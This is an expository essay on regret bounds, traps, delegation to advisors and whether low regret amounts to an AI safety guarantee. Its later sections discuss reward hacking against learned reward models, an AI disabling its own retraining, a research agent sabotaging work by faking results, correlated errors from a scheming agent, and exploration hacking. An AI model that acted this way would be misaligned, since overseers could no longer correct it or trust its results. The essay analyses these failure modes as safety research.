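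$$\lambda\, w^\top V^{-1} w = \max_{z} \left[ z^\top w - \frac{z^\top V z}{4\lambda} \right]$$

where the best $z$ is $2\lambda V^{-1} w$. The score is now a minimum over $y$ of a maximum over $z$. The expression is linear in $y$ and concave in $z$, so a standard minimax theorem allows us to swap the two. For fixed $z$, the outcome then appears only in the term $(b + z_D)^\top y$, where $z_D$ is the part of $z$ that multiplies $y$. The lowest value of this term over the unit ball is minus the length of $b + z_D$. This gives

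$$U(x) = a^\top x + \max_{\|z\| \leq 4\lambda} \left[ z_0 + z_X^\top x - \|b + z_D\| - \frac{z^\top V z}{4\lambda} \right]$$

where $z_0$ and $z_X$ are the other parts of $z$. The learner can now search for $x$ and $z$ together.

This maximisation is difficult because the product $z_X^\top x$ can create many local peaks. But replacing the length with one extra variable gives a problem with a quadratic objective and only six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions there are. Daniel Bienstock proved in 2016 that for any fixed number of such constraints, an algorithm can come within $\epsilon$ of the maximum in time polynomial in the size of the input and $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Kosoy and Pathak set $\epsilon$ so that the chosen arm's score is within $1/T$ of the best, which adds at most 1 to the total regret. In the example, the learner solves this problem at most 80 times in a million rounds.

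The ellipsoid algorithm can use the same method with nine constraints. It must also test for arms that have no outcome in the ellipsoid, which is another quadratic problem of the same form.

### Where planning becomes hard

The proof relies on balls having no corners. Kosoy and Pathak show that several small changes make it NP-hard to find the best arm even if the hypothesis is known.

A low-regret learner could solve this planning problem. We run the learner on the known hypothesis for $T$ rounds, respond to each arm it plays with a nearly worst outcome for that arm, and return the arm it played in a random round. On average, that arm's value falls short of the best by about $R_T/T$. If $T$ is large enough to make this average at most $\epsilon/3$, the arm is within $\epsilon$ of the best with probability at least 2/3. For an efficient learner, such a $T$ is polynomial in the problem size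 and $1/\epsilon$, so the procedure runs in polynomial time. Therefore, if planning is hard, learning is hard too, as long as we can quickly compute a nearly worst outcome for a given arm, which we can in all these cases.

The first change makes the set of outcomes a simplex, the set of lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The reduction uses MAX-CUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. An arm has one coordinate per edge. An outcome has two numbers $p_i$ and $q_i$ for each vertex $i$, plus one spare number. The hypothesis fixes each difference $p_i - q_i$ as a linear function $t_i$ of the arm, and the reward is the sum of all $p_i$ and $q_i$. The adversary minimizes the reward by setting the smaller of each pair to zero, so vertex $i$ contributes $|t_i|$ to it.

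Maximising a sum of absolute values means choosing a sign for every vertex, which places it in one of the two groups. If $M$ is the largest number of edges that any division can cut, the value of the best arm is proportional to $\sqrt{M}$. For a triangle, a division can cut at most two edges, and the best arm has weight $1/\sqrt{2}$ on each.

The second change keeps the outcomes in a ball but lets the arms form a polytope, such as the cube $[-1,1]^n$, which has only $2n$ faces but $2^n$ corners. The arm now has one coordinate per vertex of the graph. The hypothesis fixes part of the outcome as a small multiple of the differences $x_i - x_j$ along the edges, and the reward is the one remaining outcome coordinate. Larger differences leave the adversary less room within the ball to make that coordinate negative. The best arm is therefore a corner of the cube that maximises the sum of $(x_i -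 x_j)^2$ over the edges, and each cut edge contributes 4 to this sum.

A simplex of arms avoids this problem because it has only $d_X + 1$ corners, so Exp3 can treat each corner as a separate arm and achieve regret of about $\sqrt{d_X T}$.

In the third change, both sets remain balls, but the coefficients of the outcome in the constraints may depend linearly on the arm. The constraints are then trilinear, meaning linear in the arm, the outcome and the hypothesis separately. Kosoy and Pathak use this to chain multiplications so that, up to a constant, some outcome coordinates equal coordinates of the rescaled arm and others equal products of two or three of them. The reward is therefore a cubic polynomial in the rescaled arm. Its maximum determines the size of the largest clique in a graph, where a clique is a set of vertices that are all connected to one another. Finding this size is NP-hard.

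Kosoy's earlier framework permits these trilinear constraints, so its $\sqrt{T}$ bound covers problems that no efficient learner can solve under standard assumptions.

### Easy planning does not make learning easy

Kosoy and Pathak also construct an example in which planning is trivial. A group $U$ of $k$ vertices is hidden among $n$. In each round, the learner names $k$ vertices, and the outcome assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of vertices. The reward is the average of the numbers on pairs within the named group. Under the hypothesis for $U$, every pair within $U$ gets 1 on average, and the adversary may choose anything for the other pairs. Someone who knows $U$ can name it every round and always earn 1.

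Suppose the adversary takes a graph and, in every round, gives 1 to each pair joined by an edge and 0 to all others. If the graph has a clique of $k$ vertices, these outcomes fit the hypothesis for that clique, so the benchmark is 1 per round. Each time the learner names a group that isn't a clique, it loses at least $1/\binom{k}{2}$, which is 1/190 for $k = 20$. An efficient low-regret learner would have to name a clique within polynomially many rounds, so it would solve an NP-complete problem. The learner sees the whole graph in the first round, so it has all the data it needs, but for $n = 100$ and $k = 20$ there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ groups to consider.

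The table lists the cases. BPP is the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve with a limited chance of error, and most computer scientists believe it does not contain NP.

| Arms | Outcomes | Constraints | Efficient low-regret learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear | Yes, with regret of about $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Simplex | Ball | Linear | Yes, with regret of about $\sqrt{d_X T}$ |
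| Ball | Simplex | Linear | No, unless BPP contains NP |
| Polytope | Ball | Linear | No, unless BPP contains NP |
| Ball | Ball | Trilinear | No, unless BPP contains NP |
| Groups of $k$ vertices | Polytope | One hidden group | No, unless NP = RP, although planning is easy |

For a regret bound to be achievable in polynomial time, someone who knows the true hypothesis must be able to compute its benchmark in polynomial time. Karimi and Tan's decision process showed that it isn't enough for each rival policy to run in polynomial time. The learner must also find the true hypothesis from its data, which can be hard even when the benchmark is easy to compute. In this respect the hidden group resembles the key of a pseudorandom function, since whoever knows it can act optimally at once. In 2023 Kosoy suspected that the fourth property of a frugal universal prior, efficient learning, was strictly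 stronger than the third, efficient planning, and the clique example shows that this is true in robust bandits.

### Open questions

Kosoy and Pathak ask which other classes of hypotheses have efficient learners. Such classes need structure that keeps planning easy, but the clique example shows that this isn't enough. Assuming oracles might help, as in the work on policy classes. A planning oracle alone isn't enough, and Kosoy and Pathak ask whether adding some natural set of other oracles would suffice.

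It is also unclear whether the method extends to actions with lasting effects. A linear robust bandit has no states, so a bad choice reduces reward only in the round when the learner makes it. Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds cover reinforcement learning with small tables of states, but it is not known whether an efficient learner can achieve them.

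## Can a learner keep low regret when some mistakes cannot be undone?

An action with lasting effects may lead the agent into a trap, a state in which it can never recover the reward it has lost. Traps can make a regret bound impossible even for a learner with unlimited computing time.

### Two buttons

Kosoy's example is a panel with two buttons, A and B. Pressing one brings a reward of 1 in every later round. Pressing the other, or pressing neither within one minute, brings 0 forever. In environment X the good button is A, and in environment Y it is B. If the learner presses A with probability $p$, its expected regret over $T$ rounds is at least $(1-p)T$ in X and at least $pT$ in Y. These bounds add up to $T$, so the regret is at least $T/2$ in one of the two environments. Exploration doesn't help, because the first press fixes the reward for all later rounds.

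A designer can still use bounded optimality to choose a program here. If the designer thinks X has probability 0.9, a program that presses A is bounded-optimal, although its regret in Y is $T$.

Whether the panel counts as a trap depends on how we define the hypotheses. Suppose there is only one environment, and a fair coin inside it decides which button is good. Someone who knows this environment perfectly can still expect only $T/2$, so pressing either button gives zero regret. The learner's expected reward is the same as before, but we now treat the uncertainty as chance in the world instead of the learner's ignorance.

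Most regret bounds for reinforcement learning assume that there are no traps, or divide time into episodes. In some episodic results, the environment restarts each time. In others, each episode's benchmark takes the damage from earlier episodes as given, so a learner already in a trap has no further regret. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms designed for low regret in this sense eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. Similarly, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, explain that an agent that learns to act optimally in fully general environments must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

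The learner therefore needs knowledge it can't get by trial and error. People often have such knowledge but find it hard to put into formal rules, so Kosoy lets the learner ask a person.

### Delegating to an advisor

In delegative reinforcement learning, the learner can let an advisor act in its place in any round. The learner sees the current state and any action the advisor takes, and it knows the reward of every state. It starts with $N$ hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes how the environment responds to actions and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state.

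Kosoy assumes that the advisor is $\epsilon$-sane, meaning that it never takes an action that lowers the reward obtainable in the long run, and that in every state it takes an optimal action with probability greater than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the advisor may take suboptimal actions in almost 99 percent of rounds, as long as none of them does permanent damage.

Each round counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so the effective horizon is $T = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The algorithm works as follows:

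1. Give all $N$ hypotheses the same probability, and divide time into intervals of about $T^{1/4}$ rounds.
2. At the start of each interval, draw a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities. During the interval, consider in each round the action that would be optimal if this hypothesis were true.
3. Take this action if every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking it in the current state. Otherwise, delegate.
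4. After each round, update the probabilities using the new state and the advisor's action, if there was one. Discard every hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold of about $T^{-1/4}$.
5. If the drawn hypothesis is discarded, spend the rest of the interval on actions that pass the check in step 3, and delegate when there are none.

As long as the true hypothesis remains on the list, the learner acts alone only when the real advisor might have taken the same action, and the real advisor never enters a trap.

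With the two buttons, the hypotheses are that the environment is X and the advisor presses A, or that it is Y and the advisor presses B. If the learner draws X, it plans to press A, but under the other hypothesis the advisor never presses A. The learner therefore delegates, and the button the advisor presses reveals which environment it is in. If there is no time limit and the advisor presses a harmless third button 80 percent of the time, the learner delegates five times on average until the advisor presses the good one.

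The learner delegates only when two hypotheses disagree about the advisor, so the advisor's behaviour tends to show which is wrong. The threshold in step 4 prevents a hypothesis with a tiny probability from repeatedly forcing the learner to delegate, but it may also make the learner discard the true hypothesis.

### The regret bound and its limits

For intervals of $m$ rounds and a threshold $\eta$, the average regret per round, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most a constant times

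$$N\eta + \frac{\bar t}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{m \ln N}{\eta T}} + \frac{m \ln N}{\eta^2 T}\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon} + A\right)$$

The term $N\eta$ comes from the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. The next term is the loss from changing plans between intervals, where $\bar t$ is roughly the reward that a recoverable mistake costs. The square root covers the time the learner spends on wrong hypotheses before the data refute them, and the last term covers the disruption from delegating. $A$ is the number of actions. With $m$ of order $T^{1/4}$ and $\eta$ of order $T^{-1/4}$, all four terms shrink as $T^{-1/4}$. The best choice of constants gives, for every hypothesis, an average regret of at most

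$$C\left(\frac{N^6 \ln N\,(1/\epsilon + A)(\bar t + 1)}{T}\right)^{1/4}$$

The total regret is therefore of order $T^{3/4}$, and the number of delegations is of order $T^{1/4}$. The learner can do much better than its advisor. For example, if no action is dangerous, even an advisor who acts at random can be sane, and always delegating to this advisor would give regret proportional to $T$.

Suppose the unknown constant $C$ is 1. For the three-button panel, with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\bar t = 1$, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 at a horizon of about 7 million rounds. At that horizon, the theorem still allows more than 5,000 delegations with probability about 0.2, although five are enough on average. The required horizon grows as $N^6 \ln N$, so 1,000 hypotheses need about $10^{24}$ rounds. An average regret of 0.1 is also compatible with a one-in-ten chance of losing everything in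 the first round.

Kosoy also notes that the analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and that the designer must choose the interval length and the threshold in advance for a particular discount rate.

### How good must the advisor be?

An earlier version of the method, in which only the advisor could see the reward, required the advisor's most likely action to be optimal. Its regret was of order $T^{2/3}$. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) lets the learner see the reward and requires only that the advisor be sane, but the exponent rises to $3/4$. With infinitely many hypotheses, the average regret still goes to zero under each of them. The bound also holds if the advisor and the reward signal are unreliable in some "corrupt" states, provided that the advisor never enters these states from outside.

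The proof discards all states that the agent can't reach from the starting state. In a comment on this post, michaelcohen objected that this seemed to limit the result to environments in which every state is reachable from every other, which would exclude traps. But a trap is reachable from the start, so it stays in the analysis. The proof doesn't require that the agent be able to get back out.

A commenter on Kosoy's 2018 account of the agenda also objected that an advisor who acts sanely alone might not do so after an AI has changed the situation. If the AI is halfway through building a nuclear reactor, an advisor who doesn't understand reactors may take a disastrous next step. Kosoy agreed that this was a problem and suggested that the advisor keep a diary explaining each step of their reasoning. The advisor wouldn't build a reactor without writing an explanation first, so the AI would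 learn not to either. Kosoy had not yet formally analyzed this idea.

Kosoy also notes that a sane advisor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe. This excludes the case where people want an AI because they can't prevent a catastrophe themselves. Kosoy later addressed this case by dividing the uncorrupted states into safe and dangerous ones. In a dangerous state, disaster may strike in any round with a small probability $\delta$. The advisor may lose long-term value at rate $\delta$ in these states, but must otherwise be sane. If the best policy needs $\tau$ rounds on average to reach safety, the learner's average regret is of order $\delta\,\tau^{1/4}\,T^{3/4}$. This bound requires that $\tau$ be much smaller than $T$ and that disasters be frequent on the scale of $T$.

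In Kosoy's example, a code of $n$ binary digits removes the danger. The learner has a fixed list of candidate codes. The advisor types and deletes digits at random, but it usually recognises and deletes a wrong code once it is complete, and it has some chance of confirming the right one. With $n = 30$ and $\delta = n^{-5}$, disaster happens about once in 24 million rounds. The advisor alone would need on the order of a billion rounds to find the code, so it almost certainly fails. The learner can type a candidate in 30 rounds and let the advisor judge it. With $T = n^6$, its proven risk of disaster is of order $n^{-1/4}$. This goes to zero as the code gets longer, but ignoring constants, it is still 0.43 for 30 digits.

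### Asking a mentor when any error may be the last

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not require a list of hypotheses about the environment. In each round the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who then shows it the right action. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

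Sublinear regret in the usual sense is far too weak here. An agent that takes a risk of 0.001 in every round has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds and almost no chance of surviving 10,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to go to zero as $T$ grows and the number of questions to grow more slowly than $T$.

The agent never sees its payoffs. To learn from the mentor's answers, it relies on an assumption called local generalization. If the mentor's policy is $\pi^m$ and the payoff function in round $t$ is $\mu_t$, then for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$

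$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \leq L\,\|x - x'\|$$

An action the mentor took for a similar input is therefore nearly as safe as the mentor's action for the current input. The agent doesn't need to know $L$.

Local generalization alone is not enough to prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a sublinear number of questions is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal regions, and a coin toss decides whether the mentor presses A or B in each region. The wrong button is as dangerous as local generalization allows with $L = 1$, so its risk equals the distance to the nearest edge of the region, which is 0.000025 on average. With 1,000 questions, the agent learns the right button in at most a tenth of the regions. Over a million random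 inputs, it therefore presses the wrong button at least 450,000 times on average. The risks add up to about 11, which leaves about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in ordinary online learning, which requires either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension with inputs from a smoothed adversary. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for these cases whose total regret and rate of asking the mentor for help both go to zero. The same holds for regret based on the sum of payoffs.

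A few questions can be enough when the mentor follows a threshold rule, pressing A for inputs below some cutoff and B for inputs above it. The agent then only has to ask when an input falls between the highest input it knows calls for A and the lowest it knows calls for B. If inputs are uniformly random, it asks at most about 28 times on average over a million rounds and never makes a mistake.

### A pessimistic AIXI

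Ebtekar and Cohen study a variant of AIXI that acts in any environment, with one or more trusted mentors. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose, which is why they call the method "Golden Handcuffs". For example, if its current plan is worth 0.9 per step, it will reject a scheme that gives 1 forever with probability 0.95 and $-100$ forever with probability 0.05, since that averages $-4.05$ per step.

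The agent normally maximises expected reward under its prior. If the value it predicts falls to $-1$ or below, a mentor acts instead. At step $t$, the agent also has probability $t^{-1/3}$ of handing control to a randomly chosen mentor for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. For $\gamma = 0.99$, these random handovers put a mentor in control about 70 percent of the time around the millionth step and about 4 percent around the trillionth.

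Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret against its best mentor is of order $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$ for any $\epsilon > 0$. The theorem compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the situation the agent has already reached. An agent in a trap would also satisfy it, since no mentor could do better there. A separate theorem covers traps by showing that if a sufficiently short program can recognise an event, such as "someone presses button B", the reward-maximising policy never causes that event before a mentor has. This theorem doesn't cover disasters that only a long program can recognise.

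### What survives a polynomial time limit

| Method | Benchmark | Guarantee | Requests for help | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative reinforcement learning (Kosoy) | Optimal policy | Regret of order $T^{3/4}$ | Order $T^{1/4}$ | Proportional to $N$ for each check, after planning for every hypothesis |
| Asking for help (Plaut and colleagues) | The mentor | Total regret goes to zero | Fewer than any fixed share of $T$ in the long run | Small for simple classes such as thresholds |
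| Golden Handcuffs (Ebtekar and Cohen) | Best mentor | Regret of order $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$, and no simple event without precedent | Order $T^{2/3}\ln T$ on schedule, more when predicted value is low | Incomputable |

Kosoy's algorithm runs in polynomial time if the list of hypotheses is short and the learner can plan efficiently under each one. It then has low regret at a polynomial horizon, like the efficient learners defined earlier. But if the hypotheses are all programs of 20 bits, the number of hypotheses $N$ is about a million, and the regret bound contains the factor $N^{1.5}$, which is about a billion. Exp4's regret bound grows only with the square root of $\ln N$, but it doesn't cover traps. Ebtekar and Cohen's bound depends on the environment's prior probability $w$ only through $\ln(1/w)$, but no computer can run their agent, and an approximation would need its own proof.

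Pseudorandom functions give a task that no polynomial-time learner can learn, even with a perfect mentor. In each round the learner sees a random $n$-bit context $x$ and two buttons. The safe button is $f_s(x)$ and the other is fatal, and the mentor knows the key $s$. Different contexts are at least a distance of 1 apart, so local generalization holds with $L = 1$. The class has $2^n$ policies, so its Littlestone dimension is at most $n$. With $n = 128$, a learner with unlimited time can ask the mentor 150 questions, find the key, and then act without help. The chance that any wrong key fits all 150 answers is about $2^{-22}$.

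If the functions are pseudorandom, a polynomial-time learner can't predict the safe button for a new context noticeably better than a coin toss. If it acts alone twenty times, its chance of survival is about one in a million. It can stay safe by asking its mentor in every round, but then it never becomes independent. This argument holds for horizons polynomial in $n$, like the earlier one for contextual bandits.

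### Decisions that come only once

Kosoy's 2018 account of the agenda also considered how regret bounds might be possible without an advisor. One hypothesis was that a small group can rarely do something that traps all of humanity, so human history resembles reinforcement learning in which each life is an episode.

In the comments, a critic replied that people also avoid traps by thinking, citing CFCs (gases that damage the ozone layer) and nuclear deterrence. Kosoy answered that "learning" in this theory means only that the agent doesn't know the environment at the start, so it can use any kind of reasoning. Kosoy also considered CFCs weak evidence, because governments acted only after some damage was apparent and no small group could have used the gases to destroy humanity.

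The critic then considered an agent that gives 5 percent probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be beneficial. If the agent draws hypotheses at random, as Kosoy's learner does, it starts a war with probability 5 percent in each interval. Kosoy expected the agent to discard this hypothesis first, since its initial, peaceful policy would lose value much faster if the hypothesis were true. Delegation is a further safeguard, because the learner doesn't start a war on its own as long as one remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never start one.

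For the two buttons, the critic rejected the search for an assumption that would rule out one of the environments. The critic proposed giving up asymptotic optimality, the requirement that average regret go to zero in every environment of a class. Instead, the critic argued, an agent should maximise expected utility under a good prior, as AIXI does. The critic thought asymptotic optimality suited bounded optimisation problems but not steering a civilisation.

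Kosoy gave two arguments against this. First, coming close to the best average performance under a prior seems computationally feasible only for certain learnable classes, though Kosoy had no proof. Second, a good average doesn't explain why intelligence works in the actual world. An agent that thinks lifting its left arm may send it to hell will never lift it, and so never finds out that the fear is unfounded. Kosoy called this "Bayesian paranoia". The critic replied that evolution tries many simple priors and keeps those that work, but agreed that we need to explain why some simple prior works well in our universe.

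The critic's point is strongest where nobody can give advice. Kosoy accepted that traps prevent an AI from settling some long-term questions by testing, and that it must instead rely on human judgement, which it learns from the advisor. If people don't know which button is good either, there is no sane advisor, and the decision depends on the prior.

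## When would low regret amount to a safety guarantee?

A learner with low regret collects almost as much reward as the best policy in its comparison class. To conclude that the learner is also safe, we need five premises:

1. The reward measures what people want.
2. No single error is decisive.
3. The comparison class contains a policy that is both good and safe.
4. The regret bound is informative at realistic horizons.
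5. The deployed system satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

Steven Byrnes's *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021) describes how Kosoy hopes to use an argument of this kind. She wants to find a desideratum, a precisely stated property that would make an AI safe, and then an algorithm with a proven performance guarantee for it. Byrnes's deliberately silly example is the objective "don't kill anyone". If we can prove that an AI scores well on this objective, we know that it won't kill too many people, though how many it might kill depends on the size of the bound.

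### A floor under reward and no ceiling on harm

Against all 1,000-bit programs, Exp4's average regret over a million rounds is at most 0.053, as calculated earlier. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so the bound permits about 53,000 rounds of maximal loss if the learner matches the best policy in all the others. These rounds could all come on the first day, or on the letters that matter most. Over $10^{12}$ rounds, the bound on average regret falls to 0.00005, but the number of maximal-loss rounds it permits rises to about 53 million.

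Zero regret wouldn't prevent harm either. Suppose a safe policy sorts 80 percent of letters correctly and sends the rest to the wrong bin, while a learner sorts 90 percent correctly and shreds the rest. If a correctly sorted letter earns 1 and a misdirected or shredded one earns 0, the learner's regret against the safe policy is $-0.1$ per round, although it shreds 100,000 letters in a million. Even when the comparison class contains a good and safe policy, the learner only has to match its reward, which doesn't limit the harm the learner does.

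One remedy is to include harm in the loss. Let each shredded letter cost an extra $\lambda$, so that rewards range from $-\lambda$ to 1. If the bound on average regret is $\epsilon$ for rewards between 0 and 1, it is $(1+\lambda)\epsilon$ for this wider range. The safe policy earns 0.8 per round and the learner can earn at most 1 before the penalty, so the share $h$ of letters that it shreds satisfies

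$$h \leq \frac{0.2 + (1+\lambda)\,\epsilon}{\lambda}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.053$ and $\lambda = 100$, the limit is 0.0555, or 55,500 letters per million. Raising the penalty $\lambda$ barely lowers the limit, because it also widens the regret bound. The limit stays above 53,000 letters per million however large $\lambda$ is.

The alternative is a separate constraint on what the learner may do. Kosoy's Hippocratic principle, which Byrnes explains, requires that an AI not make things worse, in the user's own expectation, than if the user acted alone. In Kosoy's proposed method, the AI learns how the user tends to act and how the user later judges the results. Suppose the user has at most a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in the next hour. The AI draws five courses of action from its model of the user and takes the one it expects the user to judge best. This can end in disaster only if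 at least one of the five is disastrous, so the risk is at most 5 percent. The AI takes over only if the expected improvement outweighs this added risk. If it instead searched all possible actions for the best-looking one, its risk would have no such limit. The method relies on the user estimating the risk accurately and on the AI's model of the user having limited error.

### When the reward is only an estimate

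Regret theorems usually take the reward as given, but developers of language models often have to estimate it. They ask people to compare answers, train a reward model to predict these preferences, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that accurate predictions on the reward model's training distribution aren't enough, because optimisation moves the language model to a different distribution of answers, where the predictions may be wrong.

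Let $V$ be a policy's average true reward and $\hat V$ its average predicted reward. The true shortfall of a learner $L$ against a good policy $\pi^*$ splits into three parts:

$$V(\pi^*) - V(L) = \underbrace{\hat V(\pi^*) - \hat V(L)}_{\text{regret on predictions}} + \underbrace{V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*)}_{\text{underrating of } \pi^*} + \underbrace{\hat V(L) - V(L)}_{\text{overrating of } L}$$

A regret bound limits only the regret on predictions. The overrating of $L$ is the most worrying part, because maximising predicted reward selects for answers that the reward model overrates.

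Suppose the reward model is exactly right on 99 percent of its training answers, but gives a score of 1 to the remaining 1 percent, which are long and worthless. Its average error on the training data is 0.01. A learner that writes only long, worthless answers has a predicted reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Compared with a policy whose predicted and true rewards are both 0.9, the learner has a regret of $-0.1$ in predicted reward and 0.9 in true reward. The learner produces these answers 100 times as often as they occur in the training data, so an average error of 0.01 on the training data becomes an average error of 1 on the learner's answers. Theorists call such a ratio a concentrability coefficient.

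*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar divergence in a model trained for legal reasoning. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the smoothed proxy reward rose from $-0.5$ to $1.7$, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The answers also became longer. This doesn't meet a strict definition of reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) credits to Skalse and others, because that definition requires the true reward to fall as the proxy is optimised. But regret measured on the proxy would still have suggested progress that hadn't happened.

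Developers can check some answers against the truth before they optimise. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies how to allocate a limited number of checks and finds that the remaining regret depends on which answers are checked. In the example above, a random sample of 1,000 training answers contains only about ten overrated answers, whereas checking any answer from the trained learner reveals the problem.

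*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) derives a lower bound on true reward that doesn't require the specified reward to be exact. If the proxy and the true reward have correlation $r$, the policy's true improvement over a reference policy is at least $r$ times its expected proxy reward, minus a penalty. The penalty depends on how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the reference, and it contains the factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is 0.14 when $r = 0.99$ and 0.87 when $r = 0.5$.

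Kosoy's answer to the problem is still a hypothesis. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a protocol called Physicalist Superimitation, meant to learn the user's values reliably and act on them.

### When average performance is enough

*Low-Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, only average behaviour over long periods matters, and developers can retrain a misbehaving system before it does serious damage.

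In the formal version, $\rho$ is the most that a single decision can change total utility, and $k$ is the number of rounds between collecting data and deploying a model trained on it. The goal is to come within order $\rho k \sqrt{T}$ of an aligned model's total utility over $T$ rounds. Suppose a deployment is worth \$1 million, lasts a million rounds and has $k = 100$. If no decision can cost more than \$1, the permitted shortfall is about \$100,000, ignoring constants. If a single decision can cost \$10,000, the permitted shortfall is about \$1 billion, more than the whole deployment is worth, so the goal is meaningless.

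Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the AI outputs $y$ in round $t$ and is aligned in every later round. Let $y_t$ be the actual output and $y_t^*$ the aligned model's output. Once the AI has chosen $y_t$, an aligned model would choose $y_{t+1}^*$ next, so $U_t(y_t) = U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$. The terms in the following sum therefore cancel in pairs, except at the two ends:

$$U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\,U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\,\big]$$

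The left side is the total loss from misalignment. The right side is a sum of losses from separate decisions, a form that online learning can handle. $U_t$ includes the damage that a decision does to later rounds, which ordinary regret leaves out. Nobody can compute $U_t$ exactly, because some decisions depend on facts that become known only years later. Christiano therefore settles for doing as well as the aligned model in subjective expectation.

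Christiano presents the low-stakes setting as a subproblem and leaves catastrophes to be handled separately. But even the subproblem includes serious dangers. He argues that if people can't understand what AI systems are doing, the situation can deteriorate in thousands of tiny steps, none of which is decisive.

The main objection is that important decisions are often not low-stakes. The two buttons of the previous section are an extreme case, and an AI that could disable its own retraining would be another. Christiano's definition rules out such cases by requiring that AI systems be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from people. A regret bound can't establish that this requirement is met, because the bound is useful only if it already is. One reader of Christiano's post considers the low-stakes problem mostly solved, though they don't expect a formal proof.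 The same reader notes that risk scenarios now rely more on AI systems that change the world abruptly and irreversibly.

### A safety case that relies on continued training

A safety case gives the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe where it will be used. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours and sends back a paper that would have taken people one to two weeks, after which the developers reset the data centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

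The developers train the agent through debate. One copy of the model answers a question, another looks for flaws, and a simulated human judge decides the outcome, which determines the rewards. Buhl and colleagues divide the argument into four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, so neither side could do much better with another policy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a share $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
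3. During deployment, continued training keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit $\varepsilon$.
4. With that error rate, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Low regret supports the claim about deployment. Debates evaluate every answer or action, and the developers retrain the models every $k$ steps, so the agent can't drift far from honest behaviour for long. Since the training signal is imperfect, Buhl and colleagues suggest a regret bound of order

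$$\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho\, \varepsilon'\, T$$

The second term grows in proportion to $T$. With $\rho = 1$, $k = 100$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.01$, the two terms are 100,000 and 10,000 after a million rounds, but $10^8$ and $10^{10}$ after $10^{12}$ rounds. The average shortfall never drops below 0.01, so the regret isn't sublinear. The safety case is an argument that errors at this permanent rate can't add up to a disaster.

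To argue that low regret makes an agent safe, its developers estimate the number $Z$ of bad actions that successful sabotage would require, assuming that every error is as harmful as possible. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.001 and $Z$ is 50. The agent then makes ten errors per run on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of 50 in one run would be below one in $10^{18}$. But a scheming agent's errors need not be independent. An average rate of 0.001 over a hundred runs would also allow 20 runs with 50 errors each and 80 runs with none. The argument therefore needs the error rate to stay low within each run, and a bound on total regret doesn't guarantee that.

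The largest gap in the sketch concerns exploration. A model might deliberately avoid certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Its regret against those strategies could be large, but the training data wouldn't show it. Buhl and colleagues need evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial reward and say they don't yet know how to get it robustly. They also concede that the low-stakes assumption probably fails for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

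### Honesty within the time limit

The comparison class matters here too. Low regret against polynomial-time policies doesn't encourage honesty if every honest policy that wins debates takes exponential time.

An argument about prime numbers illustrates the problem. One debater claims that a large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test the number and learn that it isn't prime, but to win, the honest opponent must point to a range that contains a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to find one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

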